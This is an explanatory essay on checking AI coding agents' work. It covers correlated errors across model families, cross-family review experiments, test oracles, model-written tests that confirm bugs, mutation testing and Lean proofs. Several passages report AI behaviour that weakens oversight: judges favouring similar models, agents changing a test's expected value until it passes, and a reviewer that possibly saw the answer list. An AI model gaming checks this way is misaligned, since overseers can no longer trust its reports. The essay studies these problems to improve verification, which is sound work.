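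A second version could still have been useful in the experiment. In about 16,500 tests at least one program failed, and in 92% of those only one did, so comparing it with any other program would have exposed the failure. A single poor program caused more than half of these lone failures. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, and they warned that their result came from one small problem. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that multi-version systems can still bring useful gains when failures aren't independent.

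### How similar models' errors are

Language models have more in common than the students did, since developers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *correlated errors*, which are errors that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

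| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 | 13 |

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts every model. Whatever the cause, models from different developers often choose the same wrong option. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

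Models agreed more when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. The most accurate models, which developers are most likely to choose as reviewers, therefore make the most similar errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, removes that expected agreement:

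κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer to about 81% of the questions. If they instead agree on 88%, κ is about 0.36, where 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

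Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

They also tested whether this similarity affects judges. Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after correcting for the judged model's accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). These results are correlations. Both studies also used older models and closed questions, so they give little idea of how similarly current models err when they write or review code.

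Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5 14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was always the same. That looks more encouraging than Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the two figures are compatible because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose an author model gets 100 questions wrong, and a reviewer model would answer 80 of them correctly. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the other 20, they share 12 of the 100 errors. The reviewer could object to the other 88, although its own answer would also be wrong on 8 of those.

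In that example, the review depends mostly on what the reviewer already knows. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and could be expected to know more, so the low overlap may be due as much to its size as to its family.

### Nine hundred reviews by three families

Song tested outside reviewers on the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Song kept the four conditions in which Claude reviewed its own work and added six in which GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the artifacts with and without the original request. Each condition was run three times on each artifact, for a total of 900 sessions.

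The table compares percentages for the outside reviewers and a fresh session of Claude. It leaves out 14 outside sessions that crashed, ran out of time or returned unreadable output.

| Reviewer | Original request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Shown | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Withheld | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Withheld | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
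| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | Withheld | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Withheld | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shown | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors than Claude did, but its lead in F1 was not statistically significant. The two may still differ, since an experiment with 30 artifacts could easily miss a moderate difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing in its original session, which scored 27.1. Using a reviewer from a different family apparently did not make up for using a weaker model.

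Withholding the request had little effect on GPT-5.4. F1 rose by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Song didn't test these differences for significance. Eight of the failed sessions were Flash reviews without the request, and when Song counted failures as reviews that found nothing, Flash's gain shrank to 0.9 points.

#### What two reviews find together

The case for using a second model family is stronger when its review supplements the first family's review. When neither reviewer saw the request, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors in the first run, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. The difference is significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

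However, GPT-5.4 matched 64 errors on its own in that run, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Much of the mixed pair's advantage could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews would test this, and Song could do so for 29 of the artifacts. On those, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a difference that is not significant.

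Claude also did best in the first run, when its fresh sessions matched 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the next two. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched 67 to 85 errors and Claude pairs matched 45 to 64. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the first run's total only from 85 to 87.

The counts from the first run show how far the two reviewers were from independent. Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common, so together they matched 56 + 64 − 35 = 85. Claude missed 94 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, the pair would have matched

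150 × [1 − (94/150) × (86/150)] ≈ 96.

The correlation between the misses can be calculated from the same counts. With m₁ and m₂ as the shares that each reviewer missed and m₁₂ as the share that both missed (65 of 150), it is

φ = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)] ≈ 0.31.

This figure is calculated from Song's counts; Song does not report it. A value of 0 would mean the misses were unrelated, and 1 would mean both reviewers missed exactly the same errors. The same formula gives 0.36 or 0.49 for the two Claude reviews, depending on which of the later runs Song paired with the first. Misses were thus somewhat less correlated between different models than between reviews by the same model, though the gap may be small.

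Song's own measure of overlap, the number of planted errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found, gives a similar result. Two fresh Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average, while Claude and the outside models shown the request overlapped by 37% to 46%. Fresh and same-session reviews by Claude overlapped by 60%, so starting a new session barely changed which errors Claude found, while switching to another model changed them somewhat. Reviewers that find different numbers of errors also overlap less, so lower overlap doesn't necessarily mean they have different blind spots.

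#### Code, documents and unfamiliar tools

The best reviewer varied with the type of artifact. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Artifact | Claude, fresh session | GPT-5.4 with request | GPT-5.4 without request | Gemini 2.5 Pro without request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 37.2 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Tutorials | 24.5 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 15.4 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

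Claude did best on code because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4, when shown the request, found slightly more of the errors in the code, but 47% of Claude's findings were right, compared with 36% of GPT-5.4's. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Song suggests that a model may understand its own code better, and that a model from another family brings different expectations to a document. Each category has only ten artifacts, and Song didn't test the differences.

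An outside reviewer can also object to something true because it doesn't know about it. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings (9%) to such gaps in knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because it had never encountered it. These figures are rough because a program sorted the findings by keyword and nobody checked the result. A reviewer that can look up the documentation or run the tool should raise fewer of these objections.

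The outside reviewers also rated a larger share of their false findings as major or critical, 55% compared with 28% for Claude. An author agent that deals with the most severe findings first could therefore spend much of its time on false ones.

#### What the planted errors can't show

Song's experiment doesn't test blind spots directly. A blind spot is an error that Claude makes without knowing it, but according to Song's logs, Claude planted these errors in separate sessions, so it could describe them and insert them on purpose. A reviewer from a second model family might help more in catching real blind spots than it did here.

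The measurements have other weaknesses. Song worked alone, used a single author model, and never manually checked the program that matched findings to planted errors. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, while the outside reviews were mostly in Korean, so the Korean keyword matching may have missed some of the errors Claude found. GPT-5.4 ran in an agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it worked in. None of its findings mentions the list of planted errors, but that doesn't rule out access to it.

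Song looked for the same effect in data from an earlier study, in which models checked 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 for errors. A mixed pair of reviewers found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than the model that wrote them found in two reviews, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Verification across many families

A model's genuine mistakes are a better test of whether a model from another family can catch errors that the first one misses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems in maths, logic, science and general knowledge, then judge one another's solutions. They measured the benefit as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a verifier accepts 80 answers, 72 of them right, accuracy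 rises from 80% to 90%, a gain of 10 points. A system could get this gain by requesting new answers until the verifier accepted one.

Models gained the least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in the same family, and the most from checking those of models in other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In a subset of 12 models, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solutions resembled their own.

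Part of the reason may be that newer models check themselves without being asked, so they have less to gain from reconsidering their answers again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These results support using a second family, but the comparison is biased in its favour. When a strong model checks its own answers, most are already right, and a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. When it checks other families, it also checks answers from weak models, which leave much more room for improvement. Weak models' errors are also probably easier to spot. Some of the cross-family gain may therefore come from strong models checking weaker ones.

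Verification also helped more with maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with questions that require a particular fact. A verifier can work through a Sudoku solution step by step, but it can't check a fact it doesn't know. Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on short problems with known answers, so the results may not hold for large code changes.

#### Disagreement as a warning

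A second model can also signal a possible error without writing a review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. At each token, they recorded the probability that the second model gave to what the first had written. They combined the probabilities into a score called cross-model perplexity:

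CMP = exp[−(1/T) × Σ log p(tokenₜ)],

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the second model's probability for each. The score is high when the answer surprises the second model. For example, Llama 3 8B confidently stated that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gave that year a low probability, which marked the answer as a likely error.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, this score distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model's advantage didn't depend on how much more accurate it was, which is some of the better evidence that using a reviewer from a different family helps in itself.

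The pattern was less consistent on trivia questions. When Llama 3 8B answered questions with a supporting text, its own uncertainty was a better guide to whether its answers were correct than Qwen2.5 7B's surprise (AUROC 0.89 versus 0.77). All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The score also doesn't explain what is wrong with an answer, so it would be best used to choose which answers to review in full.

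### GitHub's Rubber Duck

GitHub offers cross-family review as an experimental feature called Rubber Duck in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When the feature launched, Claude did the work and GPT-5.4 reviewed it. In May 2026, GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for GPT models' work and GPT-5.5 as a reviewer for Claude's.

The agent can call Rubber Duck after it drafts a plan, after it makes a complicated change, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. It can also do so when it is stuck, and the user can request a review at any time. GitHub expects the largest benefit from reviewing plans, because later work builds on them.

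Rubber Duck returns a short list of concerns, such as details the agent missed, assumptions it should question and edge cases. The agent decides what to do about them, then shows the user what it changed and why. In one example, Rubber Duck found that a new scheduler would start and exit immediately without running any jobs. In another, it found that new code had stopped writing a value that three other files still read.

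Rubber Duck uses a different model from the author agent, but the author agent still decides when to ask for most reviews, so it may never ask when it is confidently wrong. It starts Rubber Duck with the same tool it uses for its other helpers.

GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks that has faults of its own. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. The calculation behind such a figure is

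(Sonnet with Rubber Duck − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone).

GitHub gives none of the three scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For example, if Opus led Sonnet by four percentage points, Rubber Duck added about three. GitHub reports that Sonnet with Rubber Duck scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. It doesn't say whether these are percentage points.

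GitHub's comparison shows that Sonnet did better with a GPT-5.4 review than without one. GitHub reports no control with a reviewer from the Claude family, so the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet improved because the reviewer came from a different family.

### A different model, a stronger model or a second review

At least three things could explain an improvement like GitHub's:

- A second review: any fresh look might have found the same faults, even one by Sonnet.
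- A stronger reviewer: GPT-5.4 may simply be better than Sonnet at finding faults, in which case Opus might have done as well.
- A different family: GPT-5.4 may have noticed faults that no Claude model would have.

GitHub could have told these apart by running the same tasks with Sonnet and then Opus as the reviewer. Even a list of faults that only one family found proves little without repeated reviews by the same model. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent and Claude Opus reviewing the same code, with each finding faults that the other missed. The paper warns against attributing this result to model family, because nobody had measured how much two reviews by the same agent would differ and only one of the agents could run the code.

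*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) includes the controls that GitHub's test lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, each wrote code and reviewed both its own code and the other's. The table shows how many failing drafts passed after review and how many passing drafts failed.

| Author | Reviewer | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
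| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 gained 21 when Claude reviewed its code and 15 when it reviewed its own, so most of the improvement came from having a review at all. The remaining 6 could come from Claude's different perspective or from its greater ability, since Claude was the stronger author in this test. Without the self-review comparison, the full gain of 21 would have looked like strong evidence for using a reviewer from a second family.

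The results on Claude's code help separate those two explanations. When GPT-5.5 reviewed that code, it broke 13 working drafts and repaired only 3, which was significantly worse than no review or Claude's own review. If a different family were an advantage in itself, GPT-5.5 should have reviewed Claude's code better than Claude did. Averaged over code from both models, cross-family review gained 5.5 drafts and same-model review gained 7.5. Grouped by reviewer instead, Claude gained 10.5 and GPT-5.5 gained 2.5. These averages are calculated from the table, and the differences between them may not be significant. Still, for this pair of models, the choice of reviewer seems to have mattered much more than whether the reviewer came from a different family.

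Tan and colleagues found a smaller benefit from changing families, in a setting where they could vary family and size separately. They trained a small classifier to recognise Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors from that model's internal activity, then also gave the classifier the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answers.

| Second model | Family | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
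| Qwen2.5 3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 0.879 |

Switching to a different model family added about 0.01 at either size, while switching to a much larger model added more than 0.03 in either family. This result comes from one set of science questions and a classifier rather than written reviews, but it fits the results for code. A large model from the same family as the model being checked was a better reviewer than a small model from a different family.

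A weaker or cheaper reviewer can still be useful if it does something the author agent didn't, such as run extra tests, as Zhang and colleagues' inexpensive critic did.

A new reviewer may also be stricter or more lenient than the old one, which can be mistaken for a difference in which errors it can detect. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten recent models reviewed their own code and one another's. Each model judged 1,090 wrong implementations and, for each one, a correct implementation of the same request. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 were much stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

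None of the ten models was good at telling correct code from wrong code. Each model's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. Replacing a Claude reviewer with one of these GPT models would therefore have caught many more faults, but mostly by rejecting more code of every kind. The same tendency might explain why GPT-5.5 broke so many of Claude's working drafts, since an author agent that acts on a false objection has to change correct code.

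## What compilers, tests and execution establish

Compilers and tests provide ground truth in the sense that their results depend on the code itself or its behavior, whichever model wrote it. By contrast, two model reviewers can disagree about the same code because one is stricter than the other.

A test provides ground truth only about what it was written to check. One agent raised a service's default from 100 search results to 20,000, but the page still asked for 100. A test that reads the default would find 20,000 and pass, while one that runs a large search and counts the results would find 100 and fail. Both results are correct, but only the second test checks whether the limit is gone for the user.

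### Where the right answer comes from

A test runs a program on some input and checks the result. The *test oracle* is whatever determines whether that result is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, explains the idea with a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years, and 1900 is not. If the function returns false for 1900, the test needs an oracle to determine that false is correct.

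Anyone can look up the rule for leap years, but for most programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and finding them by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the *oracle problem*. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a case in which each medical rule can return pass, fail, warning or not applied. The researchers could generate any number of random inputs, but they had no way to tell which result a rule should return for each one.

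Right answers mostly come from four places:

- A specification: a written description of what the program should do, such as the calendar rule. It settles only the cases it covers, and it may contain mistakes.
- A reference implementation: another program that does the same job. It supplies answers at almost no cost, but it can be wrong, and it may also return an answer for an input that the task never allowed.
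- A known property: a rule that every right answer obeys, for example that a leap year divides by 4. Wrong answers can obey it too.
- A person: someone who looks at the result and judges it. This is slow, and people disagree.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) accepts that engineers may disagree about what counts as correct behaviour. As a practical solution, it suggests leaving the decision to whoever wrote the pull request, "person (or machine)". If a coding agent wrote it, the agent would then judge the test results for its own code.

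Mughal and Bilal add weaker sources for a test's expected result, including what the code currently does, what an earlier version did, and what a language model learned in training. They point out that identical-looking tests can deserve different amounts of trust. A leap-year test that expects false for 1900 might encode the written calendar rule or only a model's guess. In just over half of the studies they reviewed, the verdict relies on no specification. They advise asking what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. An agent that copied the expected values from the program's output could point only to the program.

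### Nine checks on one faulty function

Suppose an agent writes the leap-year function in Python and forgets the rule about 400:

```
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after division. The function is correct for every year except multiples of 400, such as 2000 and 2400.

The table lists nine executable checks, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

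| Check | What a pass proves | What a failure proves | A fault that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and compiling: translating the text into something a computer can run | The text is a valid program in that language | The program can't run as written with this compiler and these libraries | A plus sign where a minus sign belongs |
| Type checking: comparing the kinds of value that each operation expects and receives | The declared kinds of value fit together | Two parts of the code conflict, although the program may still run | Width and height in the wrong order, since both are numbers |
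| Static analysis: searching the code for signs of trouble without running it | The tool found none of the patterns it covers | The code matches a suspicious pattern, which may be harmless | A wrong formula in tidy code |
| Running the program | It finishes without crashing on this input and this machine | Something in the program or its surroundings is broken | A wrong answer that nobody compares with the right one |
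| Example tests: comparing the outputs for chosen inputs with expected ones | The outputs match for those inputs | The program and the test disagree, so at least one is wrong | A wrong answer for any other input |
| Property-based tests: generating many inputs and checking a general rule | No generated input broke the rule | A specific input breaks the rule, so the program or the rule is wrong | A wrong answer that obeys the rule |
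| Differential tests: comparing the program with a reference | The two agree on the inputs tried | At least one is wrong, unless both answers are acceptable | A mistake that both programs contain |
| Fuzzing: feeding in large numbers of random or malformed inputs | None of those inputs caused a crash or a hang | A specific input causes one | A wrong answer without a crash |
| Machine-checked proof: verifying each logical step of an argument by program | The formal statement holds for every case it covers | This proof doesn't work, though the statement may still be true | A formal statement that omits a requirement |

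The leap-year function passes parsing, type checking and static analysis, because it is valid Python, takes a whole number, returns true or false, and contains nothing suspicious. Running it on 2024 prints the right answer. Example tests for 2024, 2023 and 1900 all pass. Only a test with a multiple of 400, such as 2000, exposes the fault.

Whether a property-based test finds the fault depends on the property. Every year that the function calls a leap year is divisible by 4, so a test of that rule passes however many years the tool generates. Another reasonable rule is a *metamorphic relation*, which compares two runs of a program: a year and the year 400 years later must get the same answer. The faulty function satisfies this rule too, because it is wrong about every multiple of 400 in the same way. A rule that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years exposes the fault, since the function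 finds only 96.

A differential test can use Python's standard calendar library as the reference. The two programs disagree on one year in 400, so a test of 100 random years would miss the fault about 78% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would miss it about 8% of the time. Comparing every year from 1 to 9999 takes a fraction of a second and finds 24 disagreements.

This works because the library is correct. A reference that also omitted the rule about 400 would agree with the faulty function, and Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reduces the risk of shared errors by running several accepted programs on each test input and discarding any test on which they disagree. It doesn't treat agreement as proof that the output is correct, because accepted programs can share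 a hidden defect.

Fuzzing shows why the order of strength is only rough. A fuzzer may try millions of inputs, far more than anyone would write as example tests, but it normally detects only crashes, hangs and memory errors. The leap-year function returns an answer for every whole number, so it would pass a whole night of fuzzing, but a single example test for the year 2000 would catch its error.

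A proof covers every year at once. No valid proof can show that this function follows the full calendar rule, because the function is wrong about 2000, and any attempt would fail at the multiples of 400. But the agent that left the rule about 400 out of the function might also leave it out of the formal statement. It could then produce a valid proof that the function returns true exactly when a year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, even though the function is still wrong about 2000.

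### Who wrote the tests

The same thing can happen with tests, and it takes less effort. An agent that forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years might write a test that expects false for 2000. Its tests would then pass, and it would truthfully report that they cover the turn of the century. Myers warned of the same problem when programmers test their own work.

A fresh agent may not avoid this, because if it writes tests by reading the code, it may take whatever the code does as the intended behaviour. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They took 318 Java methods from open-source projects, each containing a real bug that developers later fixed. They had eleven models, two of them with reasoning both on and off, write tests for these methods, then ran every test on both the faulty and the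 fixed version.

A *misguided* test passes on the faulty version of the code and fails on the fixed one, so it treats the bug as correct behavior. An *effective* test does the reverse and exposes the bug. For example, one text-comparison method should have treated "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a different kind of text object, but the faulty version returned false. A model that had read the faulty code wrote a test expecting false. When the model had only a description of the method, it wrote a test expecting true, which exposed the bug.

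The table gives averages across the models. A model wrote each description from the faulty code, with instructions to describe what the method was meant to do and not to quote the code.

| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Misguided tests (%) | Effective tests (%) | Methods whose bug at least one test exposed (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84 | 2.98 | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.80 | 3.17 | 52 |
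| Neither code nor description | 1.62 | 2.52 | 55 |
| Description only | 2.69 | 4.50 | 73 |
| Fixed code | 0.46 | 8.51 | – |

The models that read the faulty code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug than tests that exposed it. They also exposed bugs in fewer methods than when they saw only the method's name, inputs and surrounding code. Adding a description helped little, but replacing the faulty code with the description raised the number of methods with an exposed bug by about 60%. Nobody has the fixed code when they need the tests, so the last row only shows how much the bug interferes with writing them.

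Most tests that passed on faulty code, however, were correct tests that missed the bug, like a leap-year test for 2024. On average, 94% of them also passed on the fixed version. Even with descriptions, the models wrote tests that exposed the bug in only 73 of 318 methods (23%). Passing a model-written test suite is therefore fairly weak evidence that code is right.

Better models may not solve the problem. Given faulty code, reasoning models wrote a larger share of misguided tests than models that answered directly (4.6% compared with 2.9%). The number of effective tests a model wrote from fixed code also correlated with the number of misguided tests it wrote from faulty code (0.90). This is partly because some models wrote more tests overall, and the correlation between the percentages is lower, at 0.72. A model that reads code carefully may reproduce the code's behaviour more exactly in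 a test, including any errors. The experiment used models from 2025, so it is unclear whether newer ones have the same weakness.

Zhao and colleagues also found the effect in systems that run the tests and revise them over several rounds. In these systems, when a good test fails on faulty code, an agent can mistake the test for a broken one and change its expected value until it passes.

The experiment doesn't directly show whether a fresh agent working from a specification writes better tests than the author agent. People wrote the faulty methods, so no model was testing its own misunderstanding. The descriptions were also based on the faulty code, and some repeated the bug. The user's original request would not contain the bug, but it may be vaguer than a description of the method. Still, the results support giving a fresh test writer the request and the names of the functions to call,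 but not the code. This need not cause more false alarms, since on correct code, the tests that models wrote from descriptions were wrong about as often as those they wrote from the code.

Model-written tests can find more faults than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 20 of 29 real Python bugs, and existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison favours the model because it used retrieved context and wrote its tests for use when a bug is being fixed, whereas people had written general-purpose tests with no particular bug in mind.

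When people write tests beforehand, they fix the expected answers before any code exists, so the agent's misreading of the request can't affect them and nobody can copy the answers from the program's output. These tests can still contain the person's own mistakes, as even the tests in well-known benchmarks do, and people rarely have time to write many. A person can therefore write a few examples that settle the requirement, such as that 2000 is a leap year, and a fresh agent can add many more from the request. The author agent's own tests still help catch later changes that break something that used to work.

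A harness can also run each new test on the code from before the change. If a test for the higher search limit passes on the old code too, it isn't testing the limit.

### Testing the tests

Developers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests. The leap-year function has one line of logic, so a single test for 2024 covers all of it and misses the fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated moderately with bug-finding, and strongly on some measures, when models wrote the tests from correct code. When the models worked from faulty code, coverage did not reliably predict whether the tests would catch the bug.

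*Mutation testing* measures something closer to fault-finding. A tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each. In the terms that *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) uses, each altered copy is a *mutant*. A test that fails on the mutant *kills* it, and a mutant that passes every test *survives*. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them, and the usual score leaves these *equivalent* mutants out:

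mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

A correct version of the leap-year function returns true if the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. The suite has three tests, for 2024, 2023 and 1900.

| Change to the correct function | Result | A year that exposes the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Divides by 4 and not by 100" becomes "divides by 4 or not by 100" | Killed | 2023 |
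| "Not by 100" becomes "by 100" | Killed | 2024 |
| The rule about 400 disappears | Survives | 2000 |
| 400 becomes 200 | Survives | 1800 |
| 4 becomes 2 | Survives | 2022 |
| 100 becomes 50 | Survives | None |

The last mutant is equivalent, because a year divisible by both 4 and 50 is also divisible by 100. The tests kill two of the other five, for a score of 40%. The surviving mutants also show which tests to add. A test for 2000 raises the score to 60% and would have caught the agent's original mistake. Adding tests for 1800 and 2022 as well raises it to 100%.

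A high mutation score doesn't mean that the expected answers are right. Suppose the tool starts from the agent's faulty function, and the agent's suite contains a test that expects false for 2000. A mutant that happened to add the missing rule would be the correct program, but the test would kill it and the score would go up. Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, so the right answers still have to come from somewhere else.

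Language models can use surviving mutants to decide what to test next. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly gives a model this feedback. On two sets of short Java problems, the resulting tests killed 89.5% of 1,144 mutants and 89.1% of 1,900, more than tests from a model prompted in the ordinary way or from EvoSuite, a program that generates tests by automated search. The system repaired around half of the model's tests that initially failed.

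Companies also use mutation testing on large systems. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have both reported success with it. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes Meta's system, in which language models write both the mutants and the tests that kill them. Older tools produce mutants by fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another, while models can plant faults that are more relevant to the code. But a model that misses the case of multiples of 400 probably won't plant that fault or write a test for it. Rule-based mutants are generated independently of the model, so a harness that uses one model for both jobs could usefully include some.

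Research on model-written tests still seldom measures whether an oracle catches planted faults. Mughal and Bilal found that studies most often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics offers the strongest executable check, and in 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

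A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A person can easily overlook a sign error in a long proof. A proof checker catches it if the formal proof contains the same step, because the next line doesn't follow from it.

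Mathematicians have treated OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts very differently depending on whether a manuscript has a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to turn out correct or repairable, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his concern about the more than half that lack a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

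Lean's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it is a real check even when the same model produced both the argument and the Lean code. If the code contains no placeholders for missing steps and no extra assumptions, acceptance means that the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules. Acceptance doesn't show whether the formal statement means what the author intended or whether the formal proof follows the argument in the manuscript.

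A formal statement can be wrong because it leaves out a requirement, as the leap-year statement did, or because it uses a faulty definition. If a definition accidentally excludes every possible object, then any claim about all objects that satisfy it is true, and Lean will accept a proof of that claim. A person who knows the subject has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

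Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a formal proof can differ from the written one. In their simplest example, the theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a deliberately wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This fails at x = 0, where the original expression is 1 and the factorised one is −1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

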